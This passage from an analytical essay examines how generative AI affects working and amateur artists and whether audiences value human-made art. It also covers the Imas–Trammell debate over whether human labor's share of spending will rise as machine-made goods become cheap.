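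Counting job listings avoids that problem and shows a larger fall. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* describes a study of 1.4 million listings from July 2021 to July 2023. Listings for work that AI could easily automate fell by 21% relative to listings for more manual work. The fall was 17% for image creation, according to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), which also cites evidence that some freelancers left their platform.

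These studies cover the first months of tools that have since improved greatly. More recent evidence comes mainly from surveys of artists. In March and April 2026, the newspaper Nikkei and Japan's Freelance Association surveyed about 300 illustrators, designers and other visual creators. Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact* reports that 22% had lost income because of AI in the past year, 9% had gained and 49% had seen no change. A fifth of those who lost income, or about 4% of the whole sample, said their sales had fallen by half or more. They most often blamed clients who had replaced their orders with AI. The true share who lost income could be lower, because the association has an interest in the subject and people who have lost work may be more likely to respond.

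Many of the artists who feel threatened by AI also use it. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), researchers interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, 11 of them in design and media. Ten of the 11 used AI, and seven said it was replacing human work. One designer said a logo used to take three to five days and AI could now make one in 15 minutes at most. A designer who charges by the logo benefits from this speed until clients realise they can make the logo themselves.

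Anthropic (2025) had Claude interview 125 people in creative professions, about half of them writers. Of those interviewed, 97% said AI saved them time and 68% said it improved their work, but 70% mentioned trying to manage how their peers judged them for using it. A creative director admitted that a product photographer who used to charge $2,000 a day no longer got the work. Anthropic found its interviewees on piecework websites, and they seem unusually friendly to AI. By comparison, only 45% of the 1,229 authors in a 2025 survey by BookBub, a book promotion service, used AI in their work.

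Official American statistics show no collapse in artists' pay. In the Association for Cultural Economics International's *Creative work in the age of generative AI*, the economist Christos Makridis compares artistic occupations in which language models could do many of the tasks with those in which they could do fewer. He reports that pay in the more exposed occupations did not clearly fall after ChatGPT's release. The results for employment were mixed, and hours changed more clearly than pay.

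Makridis's data end in 2024, according to W. P. Carey School of Business' *Post-ChatGPT* (2026), and the comparison would miss a loss that hit all artists equally. He also ranks occupations by what language models can do, so he may underrate the threat to illustrators, who compete mainly with image generators. Still, if AI had ruined most professional artists by 2024, national pay data would probably have shown some sign of it. A freelancer who loses a few small jobs on Upwork may still earn most of her income elsewhere.

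### Artists who sell to audiences

Clementine Collett, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, surveyed 258 published novelists in the UK in 2025. According to the university's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, 39% said AI had already reduced their income, and 85% expected it to reduce their future income. Just over half (51%) thought AI was likely to replace their work as fiction writers entirely.

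Some of that 39% had lost other work that supported their novel writing. If a novelist pays her rent by writing advertising copy, losing that work to AI can make it harder for her to finish a book, even if no readers switch to AI-written novels. *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel* (Collett, 2025) also recommends government measures to protect British literature, so its survey is in some sense part of a campaign, though that doesn't make the novelists' worries less real.

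Novelists also face far more competition for readers. New e-books on Amazon rose from about 120,000 a month in late 2022 to about 300,000 in late 2025, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*. *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) estimates that more than half of the books released in 2025 contained AI text. Readers use these books less than other books. Writers who were publishing before the boom now release more books, and their output of books without AI has held steady.

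In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how AI books affect the rest of the market. They ran an AI detector over the full text of 14,419 self-published novels that Amazon began selling between January 2023 and March 2026. The detector flagged more than a quarter of the text in 20% of them. Those books made up 12% of sales over the period, but their share had risen to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026. This count of AI books is lower than Reimers and Waldfogel's, partly because Chakrabarty and colleagues left out books that hardly anyone bought and counted a book only if it contained more AI text than Reimers and Waldfogel required. Both counts depend on detectors, and *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) points out that their accuracy varies sharply with how the text was produced.

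Chakrabarty and colleagues also compared what new books earned up to 90 days after release. Between 2023 and 2025, average revenue from books with no detected AI text fell in seven of eight genres. It rose by 35% in the eighth, which covers fantasy, the supernatural and horror, and where AI books arrived last and were least common. This suggests that AI books are taking money from human writers, because a general slump in reading should have reduced revenue in that genre too. But one genre is weak evidence against other causes, and revenue per book had risen in 2024 before it fell.

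AI-generated music makes up a large share of new tracks but very little of what people listen to. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that the streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 AI-generated tracks a day, which is more than half of all new tracks on peak days. These tracks attract between 1% and 3% of streams. Deezer also found that up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning that somebody had faked the plays to collect royalties. If 85% are still fraudulent, real listening to AI music accounts for less than half of one percent of all streams.

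Many people nonetheless have a little AI music in their collections, whether or not they know it. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 57% of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services already had at least one AI track in their playlists. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, so people may play more of them on services that don't. It also sells its AI-detection software, so it gains if other companies worry about AI music.

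CISAC, an international body for the societies that collect creators' royalties, campaigns for stronger protection against AI. It estimates that nearly a quarter of creators' revenues will be at risk by 2028. Deezer's figures show little sign of this among musicians who sell to listeners, but they would leave out much of the damage to composers who sell to firms. For example, a café that generates its own background music no longer pays for other people's, and the music it generates may never reach a streaming service.

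### People who make things for pleasure

Evidence on amateurs is scarcer, and much of it comes from websites where hobbyists and professionals post side by side. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied Pixiv, a Japanese site for manga and anime-style art. In October 2022, the company behind NovelAI launched an image generator that was very good at this style. By November, AI images made up 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4% of new comics, because the generator could not reliably draw the same character from one panel to the next.

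Kim and his co-authors therefore compared illustrators with comic artists. Illustrators who didn't use AI posted 10.1% less than if they had kept pace with the comic artists. Among those who linked to a page where they sold subscriptions or other work, the drop was 14.3%. It was presumably smaller among those with nothing to sell, the closest group in the data to amateurs.

People who post less may be drawing as much as ever. Lin's *Hiding From Generative AI* found that after DeviantArt, another art site, launched its own image generator in November 2022, the number of works digital artists published there fell 21% relative to craft artists. But the site also began including members' work in AI training data by default, so some artists may have kept new pictures to themselves to avoid having them used for training.

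AI also seems to have brought new people into making art. Fewer than 0.5% of Pixiv's existing artists took up AI as a tool, so newcomers probably made many of the AI illustrations that appeared there. This fits Altman's forecast that many more people will make art. The size of the increase is unclear, though, because these studies mostly count pictures and books rather than people. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention an author who reportedly published more than 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in one year, and who would look like many people in such counts.

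When someone types a description and gets a picture, it may be more useful to ask whether they feel the picture is theirs than whether they have made art, which some people will deny. *A study of GenAI usage by Design Students* (Broadbent, 2026) put a version of this question to students at the Politecnico di Milano in September and October 2025. Of about 220 who answered in English, 31% felt that their projects were less their own, and 44% disagreed. The same share, 31%, felt less creative since they had started using AI, and 40% disagreed.

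The students mostly used AI to find articles, summarise them and suggest ideas, but only using it to generate prototypes was associated with a loss of creativity or ownership. A student who has a chatbot summarise reports on drought can still feel that the water tank she then designs is hers, but she may feel differently if AI designs the tank. However, only 12% of the students had used AI for rapid prototyping, so the finding rests on few people. Students who already felt less attached to their projects may also have been more willing to let AI do the design.

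All 125 professionals whom Anthropic interviewed wanted to stay in control of their work, but many admitted that AI sometimes made the creative decisions. One artist put the split at "60% AI, 40% my ideas", and a musician hated to admit that the software had most of the control.

Design students are training for a profession and work to deadlines, so their views are an imperfect guide to those of people who paint as a hobby. Of the students, 63% said that speed was a strong reason for using AI, but hobbyists have much less reason to hurry. Even among the students, more than half said that wanting to do the work themselves put them off AI "a lot" or "a great deal".

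### Do experts stay ahead?

Altman looks right so far about quality, at least in books. AI has made it easy for beginners to finish a novel, but has helped them much less to write one that people want to read. Reimers and Waldfogel find that readers use AI books less mainly because of who writes them. The January 2026 version of their paper, *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, found that authors who had started since language models spread produced mostly low-quality work, while established authors were releasing more of their better books.

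But experts can stay better than beginners and still lose much of the income their skill used to bring. On Upwork, highly rated freelancers lost at least as much work as others. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) compared job categories that were more and less exposed to AI. After ChatGPT's release, the skills and experience described in freelancers' profiles became worse predictors of whether clients wanted them in the most exposed categories, relative to less exposed ones, and price mattered more. A café owner who once paid an experienced illustrator because a beginner's menu looked terrible may now find the beginner's menu good enough.

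Experts may do better on large projects. Creatives Unite's *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it* says translation, basic copywriting and simple graphic design have suffered most, while Upwork reports growth in contracts worth more than $1,000. Upwork's claim is plausible, although its business depends on people believing that freelancing has a future. A firm launching a new brand needs somebody to work out what it wants, and a very experienced person may be good at that even when AI draws all the pictures.

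Altman's forecast is conditional on experts embracing the tools, and many don't want to. In BookBub's survey, which Reimers and Waldfogel cite, 48% of authors neither used AI nor planned to, and more than three-quarters of the non-users thought it unethical. Adobe's *How creatives are thinking about AI* (2026) describes most of the nearly 2,000 creative people it surveyed as neither enthusiasts nor opponents, but Adobe sells AI tools and may prefer to see these people as potential customers who haven't decided yet.

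Using the tools may have a drawback too. Zhou and Lee (2024), in *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, found that artists produced more work with image generators. Their most original pictures became more original, but their average picture became less so.

All of this concerns AI whose work experts can still improve. In chess, people working with computers beat computers alone only for a while. If AI becomes better than the best novelists at every part of writing a novel, an experienced novelist who uses it will write no better novels than a beginner who uses it. She will have an advantage only if readers care who wrote the book.

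### How art can outlast the living it provides

Reimers and Waldfogel use a simple economic model that helps explain how people can keep making art while fewer of them earn a living from it. In the model, someone creates a book if they expect the benefits to outweigh what they put in, which is mostly time. The benefits include revenue and "whatever other gratifications come from producing a book".

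Suppose a woman needs 800 hours to write a novel and could earn $20 an hour doing something else, so writing it costs her $16,000 in lost wages. She expects the novel to earn $9,000 and values the satisfaction of writing it at $10,000. The total of $19,000 is more than the cost, so she writes it. If cheap AI novels then cut her expected revenue to $4,000, the total falls to $14,000 and she takes the other work.

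Her retired neighbour enjoys writing just as much, but he has no job to give up and values his spare time at $5 an hour. His novel takes $4,000 worth of his time and gives him $10,000 worth of satisfaction, so he would write it even if nobody bought a copy. A third person takes no pleasure in writing but can produce a novel with AI in 20 hours. She values that time at $20 an hour, or $400 in total, so she will publish if she expects to make $500.

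In this example, AI drives out professionals, leaves hobbyists alone and brings in people who wouldn't otherwise have bothered. The number of new novels might rise while fewer people can afford to spend their working lives writing fiction. The novelist Tracy Chevalier fears that readers will buy cheaper AI novels just as they buy machine-made jumpers instead of hand-knitted ones, Mansfield 103.2 reports. Her comparison is gloomy for professional novelists, but many people still knit, so people may also keep writing fiction as a hobby.

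Some work would still be lost if professionals became hobbyists, because some books and skills take forty hours a week and a hobbyist may have only five. Many illustrators may also learn their trade through simple commissions. If so, losing those commissions would mean fewer beginners become experts. Musicians may adapt more easily. Makridis points out that after digital downloads cut CD sales, musicians turned to live performance and, later, to streaming.

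Superintelligence could also reverse part of the loss. If there were no paid work left, the woman in the example might go back to her novel, provided she had some other income to live on. Altman's prediction that people will go on expressing their creativity would then come true for her, though writing would not be her career.

The model holds satisfaction fixed, which is probably too optimistic about hobbyists. Kim and his co-authors note that artists on Pixiv value attention for its own sake, and they found that each illustration attracted fewer bookmarks after the AI launch. Hobbyists who draw because strangers save their pictures have therefore lost something, even if they never earned money from their art. People who draw for their family, such as a father making birthday cards for his daughter, have less to fear unless their relatives start turning to AI instead.

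## Do audiences care whether a person made the work?

People often confuse two questions: whether audiences can tell unlabeled AI work from human work, and whether they value work less once they know AI made it. A woman might be unable to tell that a chatbot wrote her husband's love letter, and still mind very much when she finds out. If the same is true of audiences for songs and novels, human artists depend on honest labels, because audiences won't be able to identify their work without them.

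### Can people tell?

Most people now can't reliably tell AI-generated music from music made by a person. For *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) played pairs of songs to volunteers and paid participants in mid-2025. One song in each pair came from Suno, a service that turns written prompts into music, and the other from an independent musician. When the researchers paired songs at random, listeners who picked one of the two as the AI song were right 53% of the time, no better than chance. When the two songs were very similar, they were right 66% of the time, perhaps because they could ignore style and concentrate on the voice and the sound. People who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better, and older people did worse.

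Every pair contained exactly one AI song, but in 43% of the answers listeners said that both songs were AI, that neither was, or that they couldn't tell. The percentages above leave out those answers, so they overstate how well listeners did. With them included, listeners picked out the AI song only about a third of the time.

The most widely repeated figure is more dramatic but less informative. Deezer (2025) announced that 97% of 9,000 people in eight countries failed to identify which of three tracks were AI-generated. Two were AI rock songs and the third was an excerpt from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025). If people had to judge all three correctly to pass, someone guessing at random would fail 87.5% of the time. A 97% failure rate would then be worse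 than guessing, so something about these tracks probably misled people. But we can't learn much about music in general from three rock tracks.

AI songs can sound more human than songs by people. In blind comparisons for *Melody or Machine* (2025), listeners rated songs from several AI generators as more realistic than human-made songs.

Whether readers prefer human writing to AI writing depends on the reader and on how the AI was trained. In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery mixed poems by Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson and others with imitations by an early version of ChatGPT. Non-expert readers told them apart 47% of the time and tended to prefer the imitations. In 2025 Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon tested trained writers on short literary passages. These readers strongly preferred human writing to that of a chatbot that had only been told which author to imitate.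 After the researchers trained the model further on each author's complete works, trained writers preferred the AI's passages. The test used only short passages, and a reader might still notice over a whole novel that the plot isn't leading anywhere.

### What a label does

Researchers test whether people care who made a work by showing them the same work under different labels. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports the largest set of these experiments, 16 with a total of 27,491 participants. People rated creative writing lower when they believed an AI had written it or helped write it, mainly because it seemed less authentic. The penalty persisted across different kinds of writing, and the researchers tried several ways to reduce it, with little success.

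But people give up nothing when they give a story a low rating. Abel and Johnson had GPT-4 write a short story in the style of the author Jason Brown and gave it to more than 650 people, telling only half of them that an AI had written it. Those who knew judged the story more harshly, yet they were willing to give up as much money and time to read the ending as those who didn't. They may have disapproved of the AI authorship but still wanted to know what happened.

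In music, the effect seems to depend on the genre. *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026) compared human and AI songs with and without labels in a 2024 experiment. Without labels, people were more inclined to replay the AI songs. When the songs were labelled as AI, people were less inclined to replay them and would pay less to listen, mainly among pop listeners. In a separate experiment with electronic dance music, the label made no difference, even for songs with vocals. This may be because pop songs are often presented as being about the singer's own heartbreak, while people mostly want a dance track to be good to dance to.

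Columbia Business School describes experiments in which people valued art labelled as AI-made 62% less than art labelled as human-made, but only when they saw the two side by side. A shopper choosing between labelled prints would make that comparison, but someone who half-hears a song in a café probably wouldn't. Research described by MIT Sloan also found that people favoured work they knew was human-made, without rating work lower when they knew it was AI-made. That study tested persuasive writing such as advertisements, which may be why it found no penalty. Still, labelling work as human-made might help artists more than labelling other work as AI-made.

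People accept some uses of AI in art more readily than others. Wendel reports that in the 2026 Deezer-Ipsos survey, 54% thought it unacceptable for their favourite artist to create a whole track with little human involvement, but 45% accepted AI for producing, mixing or mastering. Likewise, experiments on images in *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* found that people valued joint work by artists and AI less than purely human work but more than purely AI work. Guiding the AI more closely doesn't necessarily make people value the result more. *Personalizing AI art boosts credit, not beauty* (2026) found that people gave users more credit for pictures made with a personalised AI but did not find the pictures more beautiful.

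Buyers who need a picture only for a practical purpose seem to care least whether a person made it. Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied an online image marketplace that began to admit AI work, and found that AI images crowded out human work while the quality and variety of what people bought went up. ECU, an American university, unintentionally gave an example of the same attitude when it illustrated its announcement, *Research reveals consumers value human-created art over AI art* (2026), with a cartoon of the researchers that an AI had generated in a minute or two.

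### The value of owning the only copy

Alex Imas and Graelin Mandel ran an auction that tested whether being the only copy adds more value to human-made art than to AI-generated art. People bid on physical prints whose descriptions varied in how much AI had been involved and in whether the print was the only copy or one of many. Imas reports that being the only copy raised the value of human-made work by 44% and of AI-generated work by 21%.

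Suppose a human print and an AI print would each sell for $50 as one of many copies. As the only copy, the human print would sell for $72, or 44% more, and the AI print for $60.50, or 21% more. If the human print already sold for more, being unique would widen the gap, because it would multiply the ratio of the human print's price to the AI print's price by 1.44/1.21, or about 1.19.

Imas and Mandel attribute the difference to a feeling that AI work is reproducible, however many copies are said to exist. A buyer may suspect that somebody could run the prompt again, whereas a painter can't make quite the same picture twice. If so, the difference is partly due to a lack of trust, and a seller who could credibly promise never to produce another copy might reduce it. The auction doesn't distinguish this explanation from another possibility, that people want a unique object partly because it connects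 them to a particular person's effort, which no promise about copies would supply.

The percentages also measure how much people value exclusivity, not how much they value the work without it. Imas doesn't report the underlying bids, so bidders could in principle have paid more for the AI prints overall. Most art also isn't exclusive. When millions of people stream the same song, nobody owns the only copy, so we can't infer from the result whether they would mind if a machine had sung it. The result applies more naturally to a concert, which has limited seats and happens once.

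Some sellers of AI art already add scarcity and human labour to it. Christie's first auction of AI art, in 2025, raised $728,784, and a well-known artist's work brought in the most. *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (2025) describes one of the lots, *Golden Breath*. An AI system called Keke generated the image, and a group of British painters painted it by hand on linen.

### Painting, live music and chess

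Experiments last minutes, so the history of earlier machines is a better guide to whether such preferences survive. After Louis Daguerre's process made photography practical in 1839, a camera could produce a more accurate likeness than most painters, and far more quickly. Painters of miniatures, the small portraits people carried or gave to sweethearts, lost most of their trade within a few decades. Some became photographers or earned money colouring photographs by hand. Painting survived as a hobby and as a profession, and around 1900 John Singer Sargent still earned large fees for portraits of the rich. Most families had never been able to afford a painter, and few saved up for one once photographs were cheap.

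Recorded sound did more damage to ordinary musicians. When films acquired soundtracks in the late 1920s, American cinemas dismissed thousands of the musicians who accompanied silent films. The musicians' union paid for newspaper advertisements that showed a robot playing instruments and urged the public to demand live music, but audiences kept buying tickets to sound films. People also seem to have made less music at home. American piano sales peaked in 1909, before radio and better gramophones gave families easier evening entertainment, though cars and cinemas also competed for their time.

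Live concerts survived, and the top performers earn more from them than ever. Taylor Swift's Eras Tour sold more than $2 billion of tickets in 2023 and 2024. But the economist Alan Krueger estimated that the top 1% of performers took 60% of concert revenue in 2017, up from 26% in 1982. Many other musicians live on a mix of teaching, weddings, session work and jobs outside music.

Neither example fully tests whether audiences care that a person made the work. A photographer composes the picture, and a record carries a person's voice, so audiences gave up human handiwork or presence but kept human authors. But the cinema musicians' failure is discouraging for anyone who expects audiences to insist on a human being when the substitute is cheap and good enough.

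IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a phone can now beat any grandmaster. Chess became more popular anyway, and the website Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in 2022. Chess engines have their own championships, but far more people watch the human ones. A few dozen players live well on prizes and appearance fees, while many other professionals coach, write or stream their games. Correspondence chess, in which players have days to choose a move, has suffered. Its main federation allows players to consult engines, and nearly every game at the top level now ends in a draw.

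Chess is the best historical evidence that people can keep wanting a human performance when a machine's is better. But a chess game is a contest in which spectators want to see which of two nervous people will crack first, whereas a song doesn't need a loser. Chess also needs policing to stay human. Organisers of big tournaments search players for hidden devices, and a suspicion of cheating can ruin a career, because audiences value a brilliant move much less if an engine found it.

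### Will the preference last?

Tyler Cowen thinks people will go on caring about the person behind the work. In his July 2026 talk, he said that Taylor Swift sings as a woman in love who has just got married, and "the AI can't copy that". He also thinks Hegel's and Kant's ideas have special meaning because human beings had them. He expects creators to put as much of their own lives into their work as they can, and he thinks there will be fewer creators and that each will matter more. He is acting on this himself and has made about two and a half times as many in-person appearances since GPT-4 came out as before.

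Cowen's examples are all famous. Fans follow Swift's life, but hardly anyone knows who sang the jingle in a supermarket advertisement, so a lasting interest in human stories could support a few stars and leave most singers without work. Open Forum's *Of art and artifice* is more hopeful about lesser-known artists. It compares their work to handmade goods, for which people have long paid extra, and points out that many writers and artists already live on voluntary payments from their audience. Handmade goods survived industrialisation, but only as a small part of what people buy.

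An AI act can also have an invented story. DW reports that in November 2025 "Walk My Walk", by Breaking Rust, reached number one on an American country music download chart. The vocals, instruments and singer's image were all AI-generated. Few people still buy downloads, so it takes few sales to top such a chart. We also don't know how many of the buyers realised the song was AI-generated.

The main objection to Cowen is that the preference for human-made art may be a habit of people who grew up when all art was human. People who grow up with AI songs may not care who sang them. There is little sign so far that familiarity with AI weakens the preference, at least over one year. Between the 2025 and 2026 Deezer-Ipsos surveys, the share of people who had used AI at least a few times rose by 12 points to 84%. Over the same year, Wendel reports, the share of streaming users who would try a fully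 AI-generated song out of curiosity fell by 5 points to 61%. In the United States, the share who called AI a valuable tool for musicians fell by 17 points to 37%.

Comparing countries gives some support to the opposite view. Brazilians were the most likely to think they had heard fully AI-generated music (63%) and were by far the most positive about it. Familiarity may have made them more accepting, or people who already liked the idea may have sought the music out. The objection depends on a comparison between children who grow up with AI music and adults who first heard it in middle age, which none of these figures provides.

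The preference could also last without helping artists, because people can act on it only if they know what they are hearing. In the 2026 survey, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Among Deezer's new subscribers, 57% had some. If the same share applies to the surveyed users, at least 31% of them have an AI track and believe they have none.

False labels can drive out honest sellers even when every buyer prefers human work. Suppose buyers would pay $100 for a print they knew to be human-made and $40 for an AI print, but can't tell them apart. If half of the prints sold as human are really AI, a sensible buyer offers $70. An artist who needs $80 to cover her time then stops selling. As artists like her leave, the share of AI prints rises. When it reaches three-quarters, buyers offer only $55, and more artists leave. Economists call this a market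 for lemons, after George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars whose defects the buyer can't see.

Laws and companies can make labels more trustworthy, within limits. Friedrichsen and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act lets an artist use AI for lyrics or a backing track without a label, as long as a human keeps final oversight. Purdue University describes a proposal to grant copyright and patents only to work with enough human involvement, so that they also serve as certificates of human work. That would help only if the authorities could check how much a person contributed. A live concert is harder to fake, which is one reason Cowen's bet on appearing in person may be sensible.

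Deezer may soon provide better evidence than the surveys. Wendel says the company will let users exclude AI-generated music from their searches before the end of 2026, and 41% of streaming users say they would like to filter it out. If only 4% turn the filter on, that would suggest most people who say they want one don't care enough to use it, although some people never open a settings menu. The data would be more useful if Deezer also reported users' ages and whether they left the filter on after it removed many of their search results.

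To find out whether the preference is a habit, researchers would need to repeat the same labelling experiment for many years, with real money at stake. If people who were 18 in 2026 still pay more for human work in 2036, but that year's 18-year-olds don't, Cowen will have been wrong about the next generation. If both groups pay more, even though the younger one grew up with AI songs, he will probably have been right. The experiment should also include unknown singers, since fans might keep paying for Taylor Swift long after they stop caring whether other singers are human.

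## Will people go on paying for other people's work and company?

Even if audiences always prefer human singers, singing won't employ many people. The economist Philip Trammell notes in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) that arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1% of the American economy, and wages in that industry less than 0.6%. Far more people work in jobs such as nursing, teaching, childcare and waiting tables, where customers may also care that a person does the work. Imas counts these jobs in the relational sector and says that the sector's industries employ nearly 50 million Americans.

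Imas expects people to spend more of their money on this kind of work as machines take over the rest. Trammell thinks people will probably spend most of that money on new machine-made products instead. They have debated this in essays, online comments and a June 2026 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*. Imas is director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, which has some interest in a reassuring answer. Trammell is head of economics at Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress.

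### Why cheaper machines could mean more work for people

Imas argues that if AI makes cars, clothes and software cheaper to produce, their prices will fall and people will become richer in real terms, because the same pay will buy more. As people get richer, they shift their spending towards things with a high income elasticity, meaning things on which spending rises strongly with income. If the elasticity is above one, the item takes up a growing share of their budget.

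Suppose a household with an income of $50,000 a year spends $10,000 on food and $5,000 on restaurant meals, music lessons and childcare. Its income then doubles. It spends $13,000 on food, because people can only eat so much, and $15,000 on the services. Food's share of its income has fallen from 20% to 13%, while the services' share has risen from 10% to 15%.

Imas thinks many of the things with high income elasticity are human services. These also become more expensive relative to everything else, because an hour of therapy still takes an hour of a therapist's time. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease and usually treat it as a problem for whoever pays for schools and hospitals. Imas welcomes it because the extra money becomes workers' wages.

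His historical example is farming. About 40% of American workers had farm jobs in 1900, and less than 2% do today. Machines made food cheap. Americans ate more of it but spent a smaller share of their income on it, and workers moved into factories and then into services.

Such shifts can happen because people are richer or because relative prices have changed. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, separated the two effects with a model fitted to data from 39 countries since the Second World War. In their model, rising incomes account for over 73% of the predicted movement of jobs between sectors. (Imas gives the figure as over 75%.) They also found that the pull towards services doesn't fade as people get richer, which supports Imas's forecast because it concerns people much richer than anyone in the data. Other economists have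 found a smaller role for income. Timo Boppart, for example, concluded from American data that incomes and prices mattered about equally.

Imas's argument depends less on the size of the income effect than on what counts as a service. Comin and his co-authors divide the economy into agriculture, manufacturing and services, and services normally include bank accounts and phone contracts as well as childcare. Their result is good evidence that richer people buy more services, but it doesn't show whether people will want a human being to provide them.

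Imas also looks at what rich people buy today. In 2022, the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, and the gap was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Joachim Hubmer looked at all consumer spending in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (2023) and found a similar pattern, with richer households spending a larger share of their money on goods and services that take a lot of labor to produce. But much of that labor happens out of customers' sight, and a diner who likes being served by a waiter may not care whether a machine washes the plates.

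Coffee is Imas's favourite example, because machines can already make it well. Starbucks tried running its cafés with more automation and fewer staff, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive credited comfortable seats and handwritten notes on cups with persuading customers to stay. Coffee shops have also multiplied even though many people now have an espresso machine at home, according to a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This is decent evidence that people will pay for more than the drink, though some of them may be paying for a place to sit rather than for human service.

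### Wanting what other people can't have

A positional good is one that people value for the rank it gives its owner, so not everyone can have it. Imas thinks the desire for such goods will stop people from ever having enough of what the relational sector sells. Someone can have enough bread, but if she wants what others lack, she will want something new once they have it too.

He tested the idea with Kristof Madarász in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2023). In their first experiment, 118 people, in groups of four, six or eight, could buy a T-shirt that the researchers had designed. Each person wrote down the most they would pay. The experimenter then drew a price at random, and everyone who had offered more than that bought a shirt at that price, so nobody gained by understating its value to them. In some groups, the experimenter first rolled a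 die to choose people who would not be allowed to buy. The median offer among the rest was $5, against $2.50 in groups where everyone could buy.

Imas summarises this as a rough doubling, but the effect was smaller by other measures. The paper's introduction gives the increase in the same experiment as nearly 50%. When 100 people made offers for an art print, the median offer also rose by 50% if they knew that 40 of them would be excluded.

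The researchers also auctioned single T-shirts. In some auctions they excluded two of the six bidders at random, and the remaining four offered nearly 60% more, on average, than six bidders did when nobody was excluded, although fewer rivals should normally mean lower bids. When the researchers instead excluded the people who wanted the shirt least, bids stayed close to those in auctions with nobody excluded. People seem to have enjoyed owning something that somebody else wanted and couldn't get.

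None of this required the shirt to be handmade. A company could satisfy the same desire with a numbered, machine-made shirt, and a landowner could do it with a private beach. Imas links this desire to human work through the art-print auction, where being the only copy added more to the price of human-made prints than to that of AI-generated ones. The argument applies well to tailors and painters but poorly to nurses, since few patients want their nurse more because other patients have none.

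In the June podcast, Imas put more weight on a separate motive, the desire for empathy and connection from another person. This explains the demand for nurses much better than rivalry does. But unlike rivalry, this desire can be satisfied, because a person can have enough company for one day.

### How human work could take almost all the money

The labor share, the fraction of national income paid to workers rather than to owners of capital, is about 60% today. In standard economic models of automation, it eventually falls to almost nothing if machines can do everything people do. Trammell thinks economists reach this conclusion too quickly because they ignore human-intrinsic goods, such as a concert by a human violinist, which a robot can't provide even if it plays perfectly.

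Trammell illustrates the point with a formula for how satisfied people are, u, when they have K machine-made goods and L units of human labor:

u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

Here e is a constant, about 2.72, and e^−K shrinks towards zero as K grows, so machine-made goods can provide at most 10 units of satisfaction. Human labor can provide at most 1. People in this example don't care much about human labor and could live well without it.

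Prices settle in proportion to what one more unit of each good is worth to buyers. Otherwise, buyers would gain by buying less of one good and more of the other. One more machine-made good is worth 10e^−K, and one more unit of labor is worth e^−L. Spending on each is that value times the quantity. The table fixes human labor at L = 1 and lets K, the number of machine-made goods, grow, because the number of robots can grow much faster than the number of people.

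| Machine-made goods (K) | Value of one more | Spending on machine-made goods | Spending on labor | Labor's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 2 | 1.35 | 2.71 | 0.37 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.37 | 99% |

Labor's share rises from 9% to 99% because machine-made goods have become so plentiful that another one is worth almost nothing. People don't like human work any better than they did before. But somebody with a warehouse full of cars, clothes and food would rather have a concert ticket than a second full warehouse, even if she likes concerts only a little.

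The same formula reproduces the difference between rich and poor that Imas points to. At the prices for K = 5, a person with less than about 38% of the average budget buys no human labor. As a person's budget grows without limit, the share spent on human labor rises toward about five-sixths.

### Why Trammell still expects a low share

Trammell doesn't believe his example describes the future, because it has only two kinds of goods and one of them becomes endlessly plentiful. Many other things will stay scarce too, including minerals, natural beaches, historical artefacts, patented products and clear flight paths for private jets. Mining accounts for 1.2% of the American economy, slightly more than arts, entertainment and recreation. Money that people no longer need for cars could go to the owners of lithium or beaches.

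Some machine-made services could also keep their value because buyers compete with each other. If AI makes legal work cheap, a company in a lawsuit may buy ten times as much because its opponent has done the same. Trammell expects something similar in weapons, hacking and marketing. Other wants may be very hard to satisfy. People might keep paying for extra years of life, and a philanthropist who thinks it good to create happy artificial minds would always have a use for more machines.

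Trammell's most important objection is that people keep inventing new things to buy. He imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 who foresees that people will one day have all the horses, cheese and yurts they want. Since a song will always need a singer, the economist predicts that people will eventually spend nearly all their money on singers. A thousand years later, people spend almost none of their money on singers, mainly because they would rather have cars and smartphones.

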